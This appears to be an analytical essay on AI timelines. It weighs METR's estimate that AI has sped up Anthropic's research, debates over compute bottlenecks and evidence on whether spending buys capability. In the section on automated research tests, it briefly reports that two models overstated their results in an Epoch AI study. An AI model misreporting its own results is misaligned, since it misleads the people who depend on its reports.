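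Some readers had thought that path financially unrealistic. *Finance and AI Timelines*, a reply from 2025, predicted that investors would push AI companies to make money within 12 to 18 months, and that this would slow progress by drawing people and computing power away from research. It argued that profitable agents, such as those for customer service, need very different skills from those used in AI research. But much of the recent growth in demand has been for coding agents, whose skills are also useful in AI research, so pursuing revenue has slowed the developers' research less than the reply predicted.

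AI capabilities have advanced more slowly than *AI 2027* predicted. *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) puts overall progress on quantitative measures at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that rate, a year of progress in the scenario takes about 18 months. Revenue was slightly ahead of the prediction and compute was mostly on pace, although Lifland and Kokotajlo guessed that no company had yet trained a model with substantially more compute than GPT-4.5.

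The shortfall was largest in what AI could do. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairs to real software, the scenario's forecast was 85% by mid-2025, but the best model reached 74.5%. AI was also speeding up research less than predicted, mainly because Lifland and Kokotajlo had overestimated how much it was already helping at the start. Progress on time horizons was at 104% of the pace of a typical run of their April 2025 model, but only 66% of the pace of the curve they had published, which contained an error.

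They used the grade to make a new forecast. At 65% of the original pace, the scenario's transition from fully automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. When they also allowed for slower growth in training compute and staff, the transition moved to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. They therefore expected the slowdown in inputs to delay the transition by about a year or less. In their model, AI can take over research work, which is partly why this delay is much shorter than those of Whitfill and colleagues.

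*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reports that the grade had improved to between 70% and 90% by August. The update dropped some old predictions, including benchmark scores for mid-2025, so the two grades do not cover exactly the same predictions. At 75% of the predicted pace, the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027. The scenario's writers graded their own predictions, but most of the measures are public.

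Compared with the scenario, spending arrived on time or early and capability arrived late. Lifland and Kokotajlo had therefore expected too much capability from a given amount of spending, at least in the first year, though a single scenario cannot establish how much capability a given amount buys. The gap in capability narrowed during 2026, and *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) estimates that by November AI's contribution to the speed of research was five months ahead of the scenario.

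## When AI does part of the research

A company can make faster progress without raising its spending if its AI systems do some of the research. A better model writes experiment code and finds faults in failed training runs more quickly, so the same staff get through more work. That work produces a better model, which can help more. Forecasts that assume research labour grows only as fast as a company can hire leave out this feedback loop.

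Davidson splits the loop into three stages. First, a more capable model gives the company more research labour. That labour then adds to total research effort, though by less if the company lacks chips for experiments. Finally, the extra effort makes the next model more capable, with diminishing returns.

Whether the loop speeds itself up depends on how these stages combine. In the research equation given earlier, suppose that experiment compute stays fixed and that research labour grows in proportion to *A*^κ, where *A* is the quality of the methods. The growth rate of *A* is then proportional to

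*A*^(αλκ − β)

and it rises over time only if αλκ is greater than β. With the values used before (α = 0.67, λ = 0.7 and β = 0.74), κ has to exceed about 1.58, so each doubling of *A* must roughly triple the research labour. If better methods only let the company run more copies of the same AI researcher on the same chips, κ would be about 1, which is too low. The copies would also have to get better at research. Below the threshold, AI help still makes progress faster than it would otherwise be, but progress slows down again unless compute keeps growing.

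### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most detailed outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A METR team equal to about two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic supplied free tokens, which the team used mostly to analyse data.

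Anthropic gave METR unusually wide access. METR's own list of what it could access, quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, also includes measures of pre-training and reinforcement learning, scores for unreleased models and forecasts for a future one. But Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR could not freely explore Anthropic's internal systems or use its unreleased models.

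METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR stressed that this estimate is uncertain and would not be surprised if the speedup were near 1.3 times or near 3 times.

The public part of the case is based on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers lowered the figure to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or that other developers tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

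Scores for newer, unreleased models keep rising along the steeper line, and including them raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. Mowshowitz notes that the public models alone would fit a single jump, at a model called Mythos, with the old pace before and after it. That would be consistent with nostalgebraist's idea that Anthropic got a one-off gain from adopting large-scale reinforcement learning late.

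Outsiders cannot check most of the rest. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did not want confidential details to help its competitors move faster. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks, according to Bot Mutiny. Partway through, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides compute between capabilities and safety. One member of METR's team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. METR said its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies.

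Anthropic's private estimate of the speed-up from AI was close to METR's. In a public report in August, the company said the speed-up was less than twofold. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models Anthropic had in mid-July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The agreement between the two estimates is only modest evidence that they are right, because both draw on Anthropic's data.

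### How much of the speed-up AI caused

Capability can rise faster because a company trains with more compute or because its methods improve faster. METR is confident that faster growth in Anthropic's training compute did not cause the acceleration. The other possible causes are AI assistance, extra staff, extra compute for experiments, and one-off improvements that people would have found anyway.

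METR thinks factors other than AI probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025. It guesses that AI accounts for a majority of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, notes that Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for this judgement. Cotra took no part in METR's project and did not see the unredacted version.

Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project infer from METR's figures that AI alone has made progress about 1.7 times as fast. The index rose 1.9 times as fast as before, and they probably attributed 80% of the extra 0.9 to AI, which gives a factor of 1.72. Splitting the speed-up on a logarithmic scale gives nearly the same answer, since 1.9^0.8 is 1.67. The choice of index slope matters far more, because starting from 1.4, the figure for all developers, would give AI a factor of only about 1.3.

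Tadepalli (2026) argues in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* that the attribution has a gap, because METR ruled out training compute as the cause but not experiment compute. When AI makes researchers more productive, a sensible company gives them more chips to test their ideas, so Anthropic has probably expanded experiment compute faster than its old trend. Tadepalli uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research to estimate that twice the trend level of experiment compute would make overall progress 1.24 times as fast, even with no change in AI assistance.

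Tadepalli's objection is serious because, if it is right, part of the research speedup that seems to come from AI comes from buying more chips. Anthropic could settle the point by publishing how much compute it uses for experiments.

### How much faster the researchers would have to be

Doubling overall progress requires much more than doubling research labour. Cotra starts with a doubling of progress and works out how much faster methods must improve to produce it. Suppose that better methods and larger training runs used to contribute equally to growth in effective compute. If total growth doubles while the contribution from training runs stays the same, methods must improve three times as fast. If methods used to supply two thirds of the growth instead, they must improve 2.5 times as fast.

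Better methods also depend on experiment compute, not only labour. If the two matter equally and experiment compute stays on trend, the speed-up in labour has to be the square of the speed-up in methods. For a two- to threefold speed-up in methods, Cotra therefore gets a four- to ninefold speed-up in labour. Faster progress also uses up the easier ideas sooner, so the help from AI must keep growing to hold the new pace. Cotra thinks the labour speed-up needed after several months may be around tenfold.

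Anthropic's staff did report about that much in informal Slack polls in October, putting their own speed-up at 12 times. The company's public figures suggest a smaller speed-up. Its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024, but Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, applied several economic models to the code figure, assuming that the new code is as good and as concise as the old. All of them gave an uplift from coding agents of more than twofold, though some of Kwa's colleagues disagree.

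"Ten times faster" can mean different things, so these figures are easy to misread. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* uses serial labour acceleration, in which a fourfold uplift is as useful as every employee doing four hours of work in each hour, including meetings and thinking. Having ten times as many employees would help much less than a tenfold acceleration, because they would duplicate work and wait for one another. The post expresses doubt that Anthropic had reached even a fourfold uplift with Mythos.

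In the same model, a sevenfold serial speed-up is worth about 50 times as many staff. Anthropic should then prefer losing 98% of its researchers, or 91% of its experiment compute, to losing its best AI. Tadepalli notes that researchers can judge these trades, and suspects that Anthropic's would reject both.

OpenAI asked its researchers about similar trades. The median answer was that they would give up 40% of their team's headcount, or 30% of its compute, to use the newest AI instead of GPT-5.2. The headcount answer implies that the newer AI is worth having 1.67 times as many staff, and Tadepalli takes the square root to infer a serial speed-up of about 1.3. This estimate excludes any help GPT-5.2 already gave, and it comes from a different company, but it is far below 12. People are also less likely to answer carelessly when asked what they would give up than when answering a poll with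 emoji.

The model predicts that, with an uplift of about 1.3, AI makes overall progress only 1.10 to 1.12 times as fast. Doubling experiment compute as well brings the factor to nearly 1.4. This matches METR's estimate across all developers but is below 1.5, the lower end of the interval for Anthropic. Tadepalli accepts that the true uplift at Anthropic was probably higher. AI has very likely sped up Anthropic's progress, but the public evidence fits a factor of 1.2 nearly as well as 1.7.

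### The forecasts of November 2026

METR's assessment led the AI Futures Project to move its forecasts much earlier on 10 November. Three months before, just after adding coding uplift to its methods, even its most aggressive forecast gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress 1.7-fold by November. Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress, had given even odds of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029. All the forecasters now think one will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will surpass top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

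Lifland and colleagues reached these dates in several ways.

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the speed-up that staff report, as an exponential | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how far it has automated its research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift per point of the capability index | July or December 2027 |
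| Use Davidson's simple model, assuming a software-only singularity | Some time in 2027 |
| Keep only the runs of the group's main model that match a 1.7-fold speed-up now | February 2027 |

For the last method, the group ran its existing model with many combinations of settings and discarded every run that did not match METR's estimate. In most of the remaining runs, AI's research taste already equalled a median researcher's in September 2026, and automation can speed up progress further. Also requiring the runs to show a speed-up of only 1.2 in May moves the dates later, because it rules out many of the settings in which AI's contribution grows fastest.

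The agreement between the dates in the table is weaker evidence than it looks, because several methods start from METR's estimate and others from what Anthropic's employees report. A mistake in either would affect most of the table. Lifland and colleagues say the employees' reports may be too optimistic. They published quickly and warned of possible modelling errors, though they think these are unlikely to change the main conclusions. They also tried to find out why the new evidence was so unexpected under their model, but could not reach a firm answer. If the model's structure is wrong, keeping only the runs that fit that evidence does not fix it.

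Tadepalli also objects to the last step of the forecast. Even if AI can soon do all of AI research, mastering every other kind of expert work may require data from those fields, and collecting it could take years. METR's assessment concerns only progress on well-specified tasks at one AI company, so it is much stronger evidence for an earlier Superhuman AI Researcher than for the earlier arrival of AI that outperforms experts in every field.

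### Signs of a smaller effect

Google DeepMind found no comparable speed-up in its own work. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), the company reported in October that AI wrote most of its production code, but that its internal capability index had kept rising at a steady rate. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which DeepMind attributed to more compute and investment in its organisation. That is the opposite of METR's finding at Anthropic, and it favours the view that more spending leads to more progress.

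Koray Kavukcuoglu, who leads Google DeepMind, gave a different impression in an interview published on 29 November. *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026) reports that he said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in the lab's recent gains. The two accounts are about seven weeks apart and may refer to different models. An executive's remark about a new product is also weaker evidence than an index the company has tracked over time. On balance, the evidence from DeepMind counts against a large industry-wide speed-up, though less clearly than it did in October.

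DeepMind also caught up with its rivals in 2026. Tadepalli argues that this would be surprising if AI assistance largely decided who makes progress, because OpenAI and Anthropic had better internal models. But a company that is behind can also catch up by buying more compute or learning what the leaders did. DeepMind's recovery suggests that a lead in AI assistance does not prevent rivals from catching up, but it is weaker evidence about how fast Anthropic is moving.

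AI also looks less capable in company data on everyday work than on benchmarks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the 80% time horizons implied by capability scores with those that OpenAI and Google found in their own staff's use of AI. The implied horizons are 33 times longer than OpenAI's and 41 times longer than Google's. Some of this gap is expected because real work is messier than METR's tasks. But OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October than an extension of METR's trend would predict, which is more troubling for forecasters.

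Direct tests of automated research have had poor results too. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Epoch AI (2026) asked models to invent a training method as good as a recent human-designed one they had not seen. After thousands of dollars of experiments, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their results. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they had already seen the method, so their results aren't comparable. This problem will recur because each new model is trained on more of the discoveries that would make good tests.

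In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents two research questions from unpublished work. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had posed the questions rejected both results. The study dates from July and covers only two questions, but it shows that an agent can finish every visible step of a project and still produce research that experts would not accept.

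Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) got a much more favourable result in *TasteVal*, which tests the choice of experiments separately from the engineering. The model designs experiments and draws conclusions, while a fixed coding agent runs them. On eight open-ended AI research tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 used experiment compute 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt on each task by any of 24 recruited experts. That efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

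If the result held for all of a company's experiments, it would be as good as having 2.3 times as much experiment compute. With the exponents used earlier, methods would improve about 1.2 times as fast. But eight tasks are a small sample, and recruited experts may be less skilled than the staff who choose experiments at a leading lab.

These results can be reconciled because choosing good experiments within a set task is different from inventing a new method, and AI can speed up a company's research while people still supply the main ideas. METR itself found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life". Failed tests of full automation are therefore weak evidence against a speed-up, but stronger evidence against the earliest dates for a Superhuman AI Researcher,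 which would have to work entirely without people.

### Whether plentiful labour runs into a shortage of compute

If AI supplied nearly unlimited research labour, progress might depend almost entirely on how many experiments a company could run, and spending on chips would matter more than ever. Or the AI systems might find ways to learn as much from fewer and smaller experiments.

Economists describe the difference with the elasticity of substitution, σ. It is the percentage by which companies raise compute per researcher when compute becomes 1% cheaper relative to wages. If labour and experiment compute have equal weight, total research effort is

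(½*E*^ρ + ½*L*^ρ)^(1/ρ), with σ = 1/(1 − ρ)

where *E* is experiment compute and *L* is labour. (At σ = 1 the formula becomes the square root of *E* times *L*.) When σ is below 1, the two inputs are complements, and extra labour runs into a ceiling unless compute grows. When σ is 1 or more, there is no ceiling. The table keeps compute fixed and shows how much research effort grows.

| Elasticity of substitution | With ten times the labour | With unlimited labour |
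|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8-fold | 2-fold |
| 0.71 | 2.4-fold | 5.7-fold |
| 0.83 | 2.8-fold | 32-fold |
| 1 | 3.2-fold | No limit |
| 2.58 | 4.6-fold | No limit |

In 2025, Davidson's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* responded to the objection that σ is well below 1. Economists' estimates for other industries are often that low and, if they applied to AI research, would cap the speed-up at a few times the current pace. Davidson argued that they are a poor guide to AI research because they describe firms adding ordinary workers to the same machines, whereas automated researchers could also think faster and choose better experiments. More efficient methods also reduce the compute each experiment needs, so a fixed stock of chips can run more of them. Davidson expected compute to become a serious limit only late in the process.

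Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure σ directly in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* They used data on compute, staff and wages at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to see how the companies changed their mix of compute and staff as compute became cheaper relative to researchers. In the first version, σ was about 2.6, so labour could readily replace compute.

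The second version assumes that useful experiments are close in size to the largest current models, so it measures compute by how many experiments of that size a company can afford. Because the largest models kept growing, each such experiment became more expensive even as chips became cheaper. On this measure σ was close to zero, which means that extra researchers achieve almost nothing without extra compute.

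So the same data support opposite conclusions, depending on whether small experiments can replace large ones. Gundlach and colleagues found that the most valuable inventions gain from scale, which favours the second version, in which small experiments can't replace large ones. TasteVal favours the first, in that better choices can get more from the same chips. Neither version covers a period when AI did much of the research, and four companies provide little data for choosing between them.

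METR's result narrows the range a little. By Cotra's calculation, if experiment compute stayed on trend, methods must have improved about 2.5 to 3 times as fast. An elasticity near zero could not produce that gain, and neither could one of 0.5, which caps the gain at twofold. But the result does little to separate the next three rows of the table, because with ten times the labour their gains differ by less than a third, even though their ceilings range from 5.7-fold to none at all. Davidson likewise argues that the speed-up is evidence against the most extreme view of the compute bottleneck but leaves open whether compute will cap progress at several times today's pace. If Anthropic greatly increased its experiment compute, as Tadepalli suspects, the speed-up is consistent with even the extreme view.

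### What extra compute is worth inside the loop

Two economic models of how to slow AI development safely offer a simple compromise. In Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, and again in Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, the pace of progress is

research productivity × (research compute)^½

Research productivity rises with the capability of the AI used in the research. At any given level of capability, the pace of research grows with the square root of compute, so four times as much compute doubles the pace.

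Both models begin at the Automated Coder and end when AI surpasses top experts at virtually all tasks. Gan sets this period at 18 months, following the AI Futures Project, and assumes that compute doubles every six months, so it grows eightfold. The added compute makes research 2.8 times as fast by the end, and better AI multiplies that pace by ten. Progress therefore speeds up so much that the second half of the capability scale takes only about three months.

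The same equation gives the effect of changes in spending. The last column of the table uses an exponent of 1 instead of ½, so pace rises in proportion to compute, and the starting pace is reset to give the same 18 months.

| Change at the start | Months needed, exponent ½ | Months needed, exponent 1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18 | 18 |
| Compute doubles at once and stays ahead | 14 | 13 |
| Compute quadruples at once and stays ahead | 11 | 9 |
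| Compute grows half as fast | 22 | 26 |
| Compute stops growing | 32 | 61 |

These numbers are illustrative, because Gan assumes the exponent of ½ and the tenfold gain in productivity rather than estimating them, but comparing the rows is still useful. In the model by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, where AI does no research, halving the growth of compute would double the wait from 18 months to 36. In Gan's model, it adds about four months, or eight with the higher exponent, because most of the acceleration comes from AI.

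A complete stop in compute growth would still add more than a year, or more than three and a half years if the pace of progress is proportional to compute. Spending also affects when the Automated Coder arrives, and its help can't replace any of the money until then.

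## Does money alone produce capability?

Forecasts that use spending to predict when capable agents will arrive assume that money buys capability. This could mean that capital is necessary, because nobody can build a capable agent cheaply, or that it is sufficient, so that anyone who spends enough will build one. It could also mean only that capital determines how fast progress is once somebody has a workable method.

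Different evidence would count against each claim. A poorly funded team that reached a new level of capability before the big companies would show that capital isn't necessary. A rich developer that stayed behind for years, or a well-funded programme that never came near its goal, would show that it isn't sufficient. The claim about pace would be weakened if progress stalled while computing kept growing, or continued at the same rate after computing stopped growing.

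### Spending and rank in late 2026

Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, combines nine tests of office work, coding, science and general knowledge into an Intelligence Index. In the version introduced in October, 60% of the weight is on tests with private questions or answers, which developers cannot easily train for (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 46 in that release. Anthropic's newest model ranks first of the 74 listed (Artificial Analysis, *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*). OpenAI's is second with 62, five points above a predecessor (Artificial Analysis, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026), and Google's is third (Artificial Analysis, *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*, 2026). *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) gives the scores for Meta and DeepSeek.

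Spending is harder to compare. Anthropic and OpenAI rent most of their computing power, so their compute bills are the best guide. Google and Meta buy their own. The table shows the capital expenditure they announced to investors at the start of 2026, but much of that serves search, advertising and cloud customers. Bloomberg reported how much cash xAI used in 2025. Moonshot's founder told staff how much cash the company held, and the research firm SemiAnalysis estimated what DeepSeek had spent on servers.

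| Developer | Spending | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | About $19 billion on computing in the first nine months of 2026 | 65 |
| OpenAI | About $50 billion on computing planned for 2026 | 62 |
| Google | $175–185 billion of capital expenditure planned for 2026 | 61 |
| Moonshot | About $1.4 billion in cash at the end of 2025 | 46 |
| Meta | $115–135 billion of capital expenditure planned for 2026 | 44 |
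| DeepSeek | About $1.6 billion of servers by early 2025 | 33 |
| xAI | $7.8 billion of cash used in the first nine months of 2025 | 61 in August, on an older version of the index |

Money doesn't determine how AI companies rank on capability. Anthropic ranks first, though its compute bill is roughly half of OpenAI's. Meta plans to spend about 90 times as much this year as Moonshot had in the bank, but its model scores two points lower than Moonshot's.

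The ranking is less certain than it looks. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) used 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, finance and biology, and put OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra first. Scores also depend on how much computing a model uses to answer. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 35 at its lowest effort setting and 58 at its highest, at ten times the cost per task. That 23-point difference is larger than the 19-point gap between Anthropic's best model and Moonshot's. Fable 5.2 costs $26.54 per task and Gemini 4 Neon costs $6.44, so part of Anthropic's lead comes from spending more on each task.

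Capability also brings in money, because a good model attracts customers and investors. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion of it. Even with the lower cash figure of $122 billion, it has used less than $20 billion of investors' money in its history. Customers have paid for most of its other spending, so much of Anthropic's spending is a result of its capability.

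None of this shows that a developer can do without money. The three leaders all spend tens of billions of dollars a year, so we can't tell from comparing them how a company would do if it spent a hundredth as much and had nobody to follow.

### Meta and xAI try to buy their way to the front

After the disappointing launch of its Llama 4 model in 2025, Meta invested $14.3 billion in the data company Scale AI and hired Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead its AI work (Axios, *Musk and Zuck make AI comebacks*, 2026). That June, Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, said Meta was offering his staff $100 million signing bonuses, though Meta disputed how common such offers were. Sixteen months later, Meta presented its new models as the next step on a "scaling ladder" (Meta, *Muse Wonder*, 2026). Muse Wonder is the model that scored 44, and a companion version, Muse Wonder Full, led all other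 models on one of the index's nine tests.

Delay is part of the explanation. Meta's newest data centres are still under construction, and models released in 2026 reflect the chips and staff a company had months or years earlier. But Meta already had chips in 2025, when its capital expenditure was about $72 billion, more than four times OpenAI's compute bill that year. A larger share of Meta's chips ran feeds and advertising, and the company had to rebuild its research team from a weak start. In August a Meta employee told Axios that the company still felt behind the leading labs.

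Elon Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX, got further. In 2024 it had 100,000 H100 chips running in Memphis 122 days after work began, and it doubled that to 200,000 in another 92 days. At the $50,000 a chip assumed earlier, the 200,000 chips would cost about $10 billion. The site's first big model, Grok 3, was disappointing for its size, but Artificial Analysis' *Grok 4.6 returns SpaceXAI to the intelligence frontier* (2026) placed Grok 4.6 level with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in August 2026, two points behind Anthropic's best model and 23 points above Grok 4.3. xAI, founded in 2023, had almost reached the frontier, which would have been impossible without a great deal of money.

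Musk had predicted that Grok 4.7 would "exceed all current models". SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.7* (2026) describes a larger base model and a longer run of reinforcement learning on harder tasks. The extra training seems to have worked, since Grok 4.7 beat Grok 4.6 on all seven tests in the company's own comparison and raised the score on one set of long computing tasks from 20.3% to 38%. But Anthropic's Fable 5.1 was still ahead on four of the seven. On 10 November, Musk said that the next version, Grok 4.8, was "not as good" as Claude Opus 5.5, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Admits Grok 4.8 Is 'Not as Good' as Anthropic Rival* (2026). Musk has an incentive to promote Grok, so this admission deserves more weight than his accompanying forecast that Grok 5 could overtake Opus 5.5 within months.

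xAI may have had more computing than it could use well. Peers, a journalist at The Information, described SpaceX in July as late to coding agents, and by then it was also renting out part of its capacity. The choice may simply have been profitable. But a developer whose main shortage was chips would be unlikely to hand them to its competitors.

Google's year shows how fast the ranking of AI companies can change. In August, Axios reported that Google had lost many of its leading researchers, including its chief scientist, and had setbacks with its Gemini models. By mid-November it had released four models in seven weeks and ranked third. Its resources probably helped it recover, but it also had more than a decade of AI research to draw on, which Meta's new team and xAI could not buy.

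Together, these companies' records are strong evidence that money alone isn't enough to produce capability, at least within a year or two, but quite good evidence that it determines how fast capability improves. Grok improved quickly once xAI combined its chips with better training, but Anthropic and OpenAI were improving too, so xAI could catch up only by improving faster than they did.

### What the price of a cheap model leaves out

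Cheap Chinese models are not far behind closed ones, which suggests that capability doesn't require large amounts of capital. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how long models with downloadable weights took to match earlier scores by closed models. On 3 December, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind. Amazon's open-weight model Ergo was 177 days behind, although Amazon had planned to spend about $200 billion on capital assets in 2026. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found a similar lag of about four months on the Epoch Capabilities Index and on METR's time horizons. It estimated that the time horizons of open models were doubling every 3.9 months and those of closed models every 5.5 months.

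The best-known cost for a cheap model comes from DeepSeek's technical report on its V3 model, from December 2024. Training took 2.788 million chip-hours, which at $2 an hour comes to about $5.6 million. That figure excludes earlier research and experiments, according to the report. If the final run accounted for about 12% of research and development compute, as at Z.ai, all of that compute would have cost about $45 million, or about eight times as much. SemiAnalysis' estimate of $1.6 billion for servers suggests that the real figure was higher still. Even so, $45 million is less than 1% of what OpenAI spent on research and development compute in 2024.

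Published ideas explain some of the rest. Google researchers published the transformer in 2017, Hoffmann and colleagues published their rule for balancing model size and the amount of training text, and DeepSeek itself published the recipe for its reasoning model R1. A follower can also learn a lot just from knowing that something works. When OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024, it kept the method secret, but every other developer then knew that reinforcement learning could produce large gains and was worth trying again. Knowing which experiments to skip can save a company much of its research budget.

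General progress in methods cannot explain both a low budget and a short lag. Suppose better methods cut the compute needed for a given result about threefold a year, in line with estimates by Ho and by Whitfill. A follower that waits 93 days then needs about a quarter less compute than the leaders, but one with a tenth of their compute would have to wait about two years to match them. Moonshot's cash at the end of 2025 was about a twelfth of OpenAI's compute bill for that year, so something else must be helping it. It might be spending its money more efficiently, aiming at a narrower set of skills, or copying the leaders.

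The measured gap also depends on the test. On the previous version of the Intelligence Index, the best open-weight model was three points behind the leader. When Artificial Analysis moved most of the weight to private tests and added harder scientific ones, the gap grew to 12 points. On FrontierCode 2.0, a private coding test, no open-weight model scored above 28%, while Claude Opus 5.5 scored 46%. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) warns that every benchmark belongs to a particular era, so a fixed set distorts comparisons over time. It also notes that hardly anyone used R1 for valuable work in 2025, whereas Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 can do many of the coding tasks from which Anthropic earns its revenue. Open-weight models have become much more useful, but on new and difficult work they are probably more than 93 days behind.

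### How much distillation explains

Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Those outputs contain worked solutions, so the weaker model does not have to find them by trial and error.

A smaller developer can get better results and spend less by training its model on a stronger model's solutions than by developing the skill independently. DeepSeek's 2025 paper on R1 reports an experiment that compared the two approaches. After a long run of reinforcement learning, a model with 32 billion parameters solved 47% of the problems in a difficult mathematics competition. The same starting model solved 72.6% after training on solutions written by the much larger R1, using only about 800,000 examples in total.

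American companies say that Chinese developers have trained on their models' outputs on a large scale. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed about 3.4 million of these to Moonshot and about 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic competes with these companies and has lobbied for tighter controls on chip exports to China, so it has an interest in making the accusation. DeepSeek has said that it did not deliberately train R1 on OpenAI's outputs, although the web pages in its training data included some text written by other models.

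People who think distillation explains most of the catch-up can cite that experiment and the small number of examples it needed. They can also cite the gap on private tests, because a student model that imitates its teacher's answers should do worse on new kinds of problem than on familiar ones. But that evidence is ambiguous, because a developer that tuned its model heavily for public benchmarks would see the same gap without copying anybody.

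However, the amount of distilled data looks too small to replace a developer's own training. If each of Moonshot's 3.4 million exchanges contained 5,000 tokens, they would total 17 billion tokens. Moonshot trained its Kimi K2 model on 15.5 trillion, about 900 times as many. Distillation cannot have produced the base model, and DeepSeek's small student model did so well partly because it started from a strong base model. Copying also doesn't easily explain results better than the teacher's. In October, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 67% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of long computing tasks, ahead of every model from Anthropic and OpenAI.

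Distillation seems to account for a good part of the followers' later training and to help keep their lag down to months, while they seem to do their own pre-training and some of their own reinforcement learning. Similarly, DeepSeek concluded from its experiment that distillation is economical and effective, but that going beyond the current limits of intelligence may still require stronger base models and larger-scale reinforcement learning.

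For forecasting, the main question is whether low-budget developers can be the first to reach a new capability. If cheap models depend on expensive ones for examples or for proof that a method works, they can spread a new capability quickly without bringing forward the date when it first appears. So far, no low-budget developer has reached a major new level of general capability before the leaders, so the evidence still favours the view that capital is necessary at the frontier, even if catching up costs a small fraction as much.

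### Two programmes that paid before the methods existed

Governments have funded attempts to build intelligent machines before. In 1982 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry began the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year plan to overtake American computing. Its planners wanted computers that could hold a conversation, translate documents and reason from large stores of knowledge. They chose logic programming, in which people write facts and rules and the machine draws conclusions from them, and set out to build special parallel computers to run it. They aimed for 100 million to a billion logical steps per second, when the best machines of the time managed perhaps 100,000.

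The project cost about 54 billion yen, or more than $400 million. By 1992 its researchers had built machines with hundreds of processors that reached the lower end of the speed target. They had also trained a generation of Japanese computer scientists. But the machines could not converse or translate as the planners had hoped, and industry had little use for them. The New York Times reported in June 1992 that the ministry was offering the software free to anyone.

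Observers at the time gave two main explanations. Ordinary workstations were improving so quickly that special machines lost their advantage before they were finished. Faster logic also did not help much, because people still had to write down knowledge by hand and nobody knew how to capture common sense in rules. In 2019 the historian Colin Garvey objected to the usual story of failure, arguing that the planners also cared about social problems such as an ageing population, and that Americans mistook the project for a race.

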